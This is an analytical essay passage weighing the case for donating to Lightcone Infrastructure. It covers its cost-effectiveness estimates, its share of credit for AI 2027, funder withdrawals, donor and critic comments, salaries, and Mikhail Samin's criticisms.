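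He wanted to judge Lighthaven partly by whether it improved writing on LessWrong, and thought in 2024 that it would take two or three years to tell. Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency that participants pay to attend, offers some early evidence. Its residents wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong in the November it ran. Their posts averaged 50 points in readers' votes, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and made up 11 of the top 20. But people who will pay to spend a month writing were probably already better writers than average.

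### What attention costs

Habryka also estimated the advertising value of LessWrong's audience. At about $2 per 1,000 views, 20 million page views a year would earn about $40,000, while the site costs more than $1M. But advertisers pay about $2 for each click, so buying 20 million visits would cost $40M.

The thousandfold difference exists because few people who see an ad click on it. The higher figure also assumes paying again every time a regular reader returns. Buying one click for each of LessWrong's 3 million yearly users would cost $6M. Habryka's own lower estimate, based on the price of getting someone to watch a short YouTube ad, was $4M.

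Neither price measures what the attention achieves. Companies pay $2 a click because some visitors buy something, and a philanthropist would need a similar reason to think a visit to LessWrong was worth $2. Habryka used the figures to check whether Lightcone was simply wasting money, and they are weak evidence for anything beyond that.

### AI 2027 and the division of credit

AI 2027, published in April 2025, had about 5 million users and 10 million page views that year. The AI Futures team wrote it with Scott Alexander, and Lightcone Infrastructure handled the presentation. Lightcone estimates that about 100 million people read or watched something about it, and reports that the US vice president read it.

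At $2 a click, 10 million page views would cost $20M, while the two teams spent roughly $750,000. Habryka also wrote that he would trade the entire public output of CSET, a think tank that received about $100M from Open Philanthropy, for the attention AI 2027 got. This shows how highly he values the project but isn't independent evidence.

The comparison with 80,000 Hours is more substantial, because that organisation uses hours of engagement as the main measure in its own cost-effectiveness estimates. Habryka cites 578,733 hours from its latest impact report and a yearly budget of about $15M. The AI 2027 website had reached 745,423 hours by the time he wrote, 29% more. He argues that if 80,000 Hours is worth its budget, AI 2027 was worth at least $15M.

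Habryka attributes about 30% of that impact to Lightcone, arguing that the design greatly increased the project's reach and that no other team could have done comparable work. The AI Futures team's estimates are closer to 15%.

- At 30%, Lightcone's share is $4.5M, or a little over twice the $2M it needs for a year.
- At 15%, it is $2.25M, which only just covers the year.

Scaling the $15M up by the extra hours would raise these figures to $5.8M and $2.9M, but there are better reasons to lower them. 80,000 Hours does more with its budget than publish content, so dividing all of its spending by hours of engagement overstates the value of each hour. The AI agents that distort LessWrong's traffic may also have inflated the count for AI 2027. Habryka points out that much of the engagement in the 80,000 Hours report came from its own video about AI 2027, which suggests that 80,000 Hours considered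 the subject worthwhile. Even so, an hour spent on a scenario may do less good than an hour of career advice.

Habryka guesses that AI 2027 did good, but says this is not obvious. He thinks it forecasts powerful AI too early and that its happier ending is far too optimistic about keeping AI under control. A member of Lightcone's team commented that he was unsure whether AI 2027's effect was positive or negative, though he was more hopeful about the planned sequel.

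Habryka bases his other divisions of credit on judgement alone. He gives Lightcone about 7% of the credit for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk, and about 35% for the impact of *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. His biggest claim is about the S-Process, which funders had used to distribute more than $100M. He guesses that it roughly doubled the good done by that money, and is more confident of a gain of at least 20% to 30%. He gives no evidence for this, only a joke about having a proof too long for the margin. Even a 20% gain would be like adding $20M in grants, several times what Lightcone asks for in a year.

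### Funders who cannot pay

Large funders tend to take the best giving opportunities first, so a donor who finds a charity short of money should suspect that experts have looked at it and decided not to fund it. Habryka argues that Lightcone is an exception, because every institution that used to fund it still considers it highly cost-effective, and those that stopped or cut back did so mostly for unrelated reasons. If he is right, individual donors can still fund an opportunity that foundations would normally have taken.

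But institutions that once funded Lightcone are naturally the ones that liked it, and Open Philanthropy might not have renewed its support even if Good Ventures had allowed it to.

Some of the funders were able to support Lightcone after all. SFF kept recommending grants, and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave one in 2025. A year earlier, Habryka had listed the EA Infrastructure Fund among the funders that would probably rate Lightcone well but could not support it.

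Lightcone's impact may also be reduced if an association with LessWrong makes powerful people take AI risk less seriously. Other donors should care about this, even if they have little reason to care about Moskovitz's reputation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures team raised this possibility under *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, and thought the harm might outweigh all the good Lightcone had done. He and his wife still gave $10,000, because he trusted the team and saw several ways its work could be extremely valuable.

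The argument gives donors a good reason not to treat the loss of FTX and Good Ventures money as a judgment of Lightcone's work, but it does not by itself show that the next dollar would do more good at Lightcone than elsewhere. The case is strongest for LessWrong, where Rose's praise suggests that a large funder may have left good work unfunded. He offered no comparable praise for Lighthaven or Lightcone's other projects.

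## What donors and critics answered

Most of the donors who explained in the comments why they gave described what LessWrong or Lighthaven had done for them. Few mentioned Habryka's estimates. Some wanted to pay their share of something they used, and a smaller number tried to judge how much good their money would do.

### Why people gave

One donor who commented on *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* found it hard to put a price on LessWrong, then realised that the site deserved much of the credit for their move from academic mathematics into AI safety research. They used the effect on their income to estimate the site's minimum value to them, and gave $5,000. Another donor had moved to Berkeley with one suitcase during a very hard year, and had rented a basement room at Lighthaven until they found somewhere permanent to live.

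Habryka had invited this kind of giving. He thinks it is healthier for users to support LessWrong than for large foundations to do so on little evidence. But donors who give out of gratitude are responding to what Lightcone has already done, so their gifts are a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 as a matter of fairness. He chose an amount that would fund Lightcone, or at least LessWrong, reasonably well if everyone who used the site followed a similar rule. The site had about 4,000 monthly active users, so an equal split of the $3M target would have been $750 each. Greenblatt gave four times that, which seems about right if many users can give little or nothing.

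He told readers not to take the gift as a stronger endorsement than it was. He thought further money would probably do more good elsewhere once Lightcone had the roughly $3M it needed to avoid serious cuts. The drive closed at $2.1M, short of that amount.

A donor who gave $1,000 described nine steps of reasoning, most of them about feelings: the flinch at parting with money, the regret if Lighthaven closed, and trust in the people who work there. A member of Lightcone's team praised the comment but noted that it left out the alternatives. He suggested that people pick about three places they might give to and compare them in the same way.

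Daniel Kokotajlo came closest to making a full expected-value case for donating. He gave $10,000 although he feared that LessWrong might be the wrong messenger for AI risk. He also expected the site to matter less in future, because people can now discuss advanced AI in many other places. Since nobody can predict the long-run effects, he gave more weight to the direct effects and to the character of the team, which he rated among the most honest in the field. This is a sensible approach under such uncertainty, but it works best for donors who know the team as well as he does.

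### Two prominent endorsements

Lightcone Infrastructure quotes Zvi Mowshowitz calling it his top pick across all categories of charity. He discloses as conflicts of interest that he sits on the board of CFAR, that his writing appears on LessWrong, and that he has known everyone involved for years. He thinks losing LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or Lighthaven would be a major, avoidable mistake.

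Mowshowitz also believes, contrary to Greenblatt, that Lightcone could make excellent use of more than ten times its yearly cost of about $3M. Much of his case for the extra money is that Lightcone should pay off its mortgage and buy surrounding buildings. Paying off the loan would end the yearly interest payments and remove the danger of losing the campus. That would make Lightcone much safer, but it would not mean that the team could do ten times as much work.

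Scott Alexander recommended the second drive to his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* (2025). He called Lightcone a rare chance to give effectively while supporting one's local community, and mentioned that it lets his readers hold meetups on its campus, but he didn't estimate its impact. Like Mowshowitz, he knows Lightcone's work well and benefits from it, so their support is informed but not independent. Eli Rose's more detached assessment is better evidence for readers with no ties to Lightcone.

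### New features and separate donations

A researcher who used LessWrong every day called it a clear success but doubted that more spending would improve it. The researcher thought the interface was getting busier and did not want an AI-assisted editor or AI tutors.

Habryka pointed again to the old LessWrong, which had kept its moderators, servers and bug fixes but missed the move to mobile phones. He expected AI chat systems to be the next such change, and guessed that ChatGPT or Claude already sent the site 15% to 20% of its new users. He also posted screenshots, taken a year apart, to show that the page for reading a post had become less cluttered. The researcher came to support paying for a development team, but not the AI features then planned.

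Events the following year further supported Habryka's argument. New submissions to LessWrong more than tripled, and many were AI-generated text that broke the site's rules. His team rebuilt the moderation tools and cut processing time by about 40%. If that saving applied to every submission, moderators would still have had about 80% more work than before.

Other projects are harder to judge. Reorganising the site's code took about eight months of staff time, or roughly $155,000 at Lightcone's budgeted cost per employee, and Habryka says the decision was controversial within his team. He is not satisfied with the new front-page feed.

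Several readers wanted to fund one project without the others, though they disagreed about which. The researcher would rather Lightcone expand Lighthaven than add features to LessWrong. The commenter Czynski would have recommended donating to Lighthaven and wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations. Others cared only about the website.

Habryka answered that the same staff work on everything and that much of the spending is fixed. He also argued that earmarking would change nothing. If Lightcone planned to spend $1M on LessWrong and received $600,000 earmarked for it, Lightcone would spend that money on the site and move $600,000 of its other funds elsewhere. He invited donors to tell him their preferences and said he would take them into account.

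He is right about earmarked gifts, but his argument does not address Czynski's proposal, because a separate LessWrong charity would not have the $20M loan. Kave, one of Habryka's colleagues, acknowledged that a bad year at Lighthaven would endanger the whole organisation, because many of its costs are hard to avoid. Habryka thought donors should worry more about LessWrong dragging down Lighthaven, since the campus was close to breaking even and the site was not. Both risks are real, and separation would protect each project from the other, but they would no longer share a team.

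### Salaries

During the first drive, a reader posting as CowardlyPersonUsingPseudonym asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. The budget allotted $1.4M for six people, or about $230,000 each.

Habryka answered that Lightcone had already cut pay. Average pay had been half the usual level for the previous six to eight months, he had given up his entire salary, and he had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. The $230,000 figure included overheads, and salaries alone were about 20% lower.

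Lightcone's normal policy is to pay about 70% of what someone could earn in a similar industry job. Halving that leaves about a third of an industry wage, and Habryka did not think he could keep staff at that rate for long. By 2025 he reported that pay had fallen below 70% because Lightcone had not raised it for some time.

Another round of halving would have saved roughly $550,000 in 2025, a little under a fifth of the $3M target, but it would not have closed the $900,000 shortfall. The reader thanked the team for its sacrifices and said he would probably donate.

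### Blogs and groupthink

Czynski blamed LessWrong for drawing discussion away from blogs and argued that the site's design encourages groupthink. He objected to weighted voting, which gives some users' votes more influence than others', and to letting authors moderate comments on their own posts. In his view, LessWrong treats real dissent as rudeness and drives out the people most willing to disagree. He thought the same habit was part of why the effective altruism movement trusted FTX for too long.

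One donor replied that the danger of groupthink was real but that nowhere else had AI discussions as good. The donor said that comment sections without voting were too disorganised and that Reddit had too few experts. The donor also defended politeness, arguing that people irritated with each other rarely get far in an argument. Czynski accepted that he knew little about the current AI discussions and that they might be better.

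Neither side had much evidence about groupthink. On the narrower question of whether LessWrong takes discussion away from blogs, a blogger who helps moderate LessWrong said that almost all the interesting discussion of their posts happened there or on Twitter. But that blog had little discussion for LessWrong to take. Another commenter checked its record from early 2017, before the relaunch, and found 62 comments on 13 posts, more than half of them on a single post about the US election.

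### Donors who preferred something else

A reviewer quoted by Lightcone Infrastructure thought Lightcone was a better choice for donors than the average AI safety organisation but a worse one than good policy groups. The reviewer illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point on average, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, then a donation to Lightcone is worth two points. If well-chosen policy work is worth five points, the donor should fund policy.

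The conclusion depends entirely on the inputs. Here, Lightcone would come out equal if it improved everything by 50%, or if the best policy work were worth only two points. The reasoning is more useful than the result. Lightcone spreads its help widely, so it suits donors who are unsure which work is best, while donors with a strong favourite should usually fund that directly.

Someone who had given $100,000 to the first drive, almost 5% of its total, gave nothing to the second. This donor still thought LessWrong was great, but was unenthusiastic about public influence campaigns, most conferences, and Lightcone's website for *Deciding to Win*, the report on reforming the Democratic Party. Lightcone makes other people more effective, but the donor could think of few people for whom that seemed worth doing. The donor's ideal was for one or two people to keep LessWrong running while the rest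 of the team did research or built something new.

Raemon, a team member, replied that this was less radical than it sounded, since the team regularly discussed putting LessWrong into maintenance mode and often had only one or two core members concentrating on the site. That is well below the equivalent of about four people that Habryka had forecast a year earlier, though Raemon may have been leaving out moderation and part-time work. Donors who give mainly for LessWrong have some reason to ask which figure is more accurate.

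*Deciding to Win* also bothered the former donor because its authors did not credit Lightcone on their website and asked Habryka to add a disclaimer saying that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its other work or views. The donor thought it fragile to put so much effort into helping people who were unwilling to name Lightcone. A second reader worried that the project would alienate people on the far left and centre right. Habryka defended the project, saying that he usually avoids partisan politics but made an exception because he thinks the future depends to an uncomfortable degree on how well the United States is governed.

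### Samin's case against donating

Mikhail Samin, a former donor, made the most detailed public case against Lightcone in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025). He was attending Inkhaven and published the post at its start, on 2 November, because he did not want to use writing skills he learned there against the organisers. Readers had voted it down to minus 60 points by the next day. He later softened the wording and retitled it *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*.

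His first complaint was that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin said that Habryka would also rent the campus, perhaps at a higher price, to AI companies recruiting people to make their systems more powerful. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they learned this. They had meant to support a place that helps humanity survive, and would not have donated to an ordinary hotel that hosted good conferences.

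Nobody disputes that Altman spoke at Lighthaven, and Habryka included a photograph of him there in the second appeal. Habryka also agrees he would rent to AI companies in some circumstances. He thinks banning speakers he disagrees with would push everyone around him to conform. In his view, Altman has given people good reasons to exclude him, but not good enough to justify cutting ties with every organiser who invites him.

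Samin and Habryka disagree about the price AI company teams would pay to rent Lighthaven. Samin quoted Habryka's 2024 statement that they could rent it for "a fair price (and maybe somewhat more as a tax)". In 2025 Habryka wrote that premiums for harmful events could be enormous. He said he would give Google DeepMind's alignment team a discount, charge Anthropic's a small premium, and charge much more to an OpenAI team working on more powerful AI.

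Samin thought the policy had changed. Habryka insisted that it had not, and complained that Samin kept misrepresenting views he had already clarified several times. But he accepted that the earlier statement could reasonably be read to mean a modest premium. The two statements are compatible, since "AI company teams" covers both safety researchers and people building stronger models, but a donor who read only the first would not have expected the second. Without published prices, it is hard to check how the policy works in practice.

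Samin's second complaint concerned a private conversation in which he told Habryka about a third party's plans. He hoped the two would cooperate, since both wanted to prevent AI from killing everyone, but he did not know how much Habryka distrusted that party. Afterwards he sent a message asking Habryka to use the information only for cooperation. A week later, Habryka refused in a reply that began "lol, no". He said he would not publish the information but would take it into account in his own plans, and he had already told some people.

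Samin thought this made Habryka unsafe to work with. He believes that even opponents should be able to share the information they need to cooperate without fearing that the other side will use it against them. He compared Habryka unfavourably with a character in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Habryka had not read.

Habryka says he followed the refusal with about 3,000 words of explanation over an hour or two. He thought that Samin was asking him never to use the information against the third party, and that nobody can impose such a condition after sharing the information. He said that accepting information only on condition that it benefits others is close to what he means by corruption. People who want confidentiality can ask him beforehand, but he will usually refuse.

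By both accounts, Habryka had made no promise and the request came afterwards, so this was not a breach of confidence in the usual sense. Whether he should have honoured the request anyway depends partly on what the information was and who might suffer, and Samin disclosed neither. Two readers who would not donate to Lightcone still found this part of Samin's criticism too vague to persuade them. The dispute supports a narrower lesson than Samin's, which is that people should get Habryka's agreement before telling him something sensitive. Samin also asked Lightcone to adopt rules on when staff may read private messages on LessWrong, which is reasonable whatever one thinks of the dispute.

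His third complaint, which he held less strongly, was that LessWrong should cost far less than Lightcone spends on it. He suggested using more volunteers and hiring engineers in cheaper countries. A reader of the second appeal went further, claiming that a site of this size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of $1.4M.

That reader started from the wrong figure. Lightcone needed $1.4M to survive, but LessWrong itself cost about $920,000 a year. A tenth of $1.4M would leave $20,000 a year for staff after paying for the servers, and a hundredth would not pay for them. Habryka said that a cheap forum with little moderation would not produce anything like LessWrong, and that most internet forums are in decline.

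Samin is right that the site accounts for only part of the roughly $5.3M Lightcone spent in 2025. But event income covers most of the rest, so a larger share of donations goes to the site than that comparison suggests.

Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted Samin's summary among the endorsements in the second appeal. Samin repeated his criticism in the comments, arguing that the credit for LessWrong belongs mostly to its writers. His main point was that people should not count donations to the website as money spent on improving the world. He objected less to donations made as a thank-you, which was roughly why many of Lightcone's donors were giving anyway.

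### The threat of closure

Habryka announced that Lightcone would probably close if it raised less than $1.4M. Nobody in the comments quite accused him of pressuring donors, but the objection is a natural one because such warnings work. During the first drive, one reader gave $5,000 mainly because Habryka had pointed out that Lightcone might miss its first milestone.

The danger was real, since Lightcone had almost run out of money, and keeping quiet would have misled donors more than the warning did.

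The exact threshold is less certain. The deepest staff cuts Habryka had considered a year earlier would have saved up to $600,000. Those cuts and a mortgage on the building next door might have kept a much smaller Lightcone going on less than $1.4M. Habryka did not want to run LessWrong that way for long, so closing at that point would have been partly his choice.

Lightcone might also have found help elsewhere, as it had when institutional funders covered the shortfall in the first drive, but Habryka could not count on that happening again. One small donor had predicted a rescue of this kind, and wondered whether small gifts mattered if large donors would always step in.

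Habryka's behaviour during the second drive does not suggest that he was trying to exploit people's fear as much as possible. He left the $1.4M threshold off the progress bar partly so that donors would not fixate on it. When a researcher who felt indebted to Lighthaven, but had recently taken a pay cut and received a large medical bill, asked how much to give, Habryka recommended a symbolic amount and told the researcher to build up savings first.
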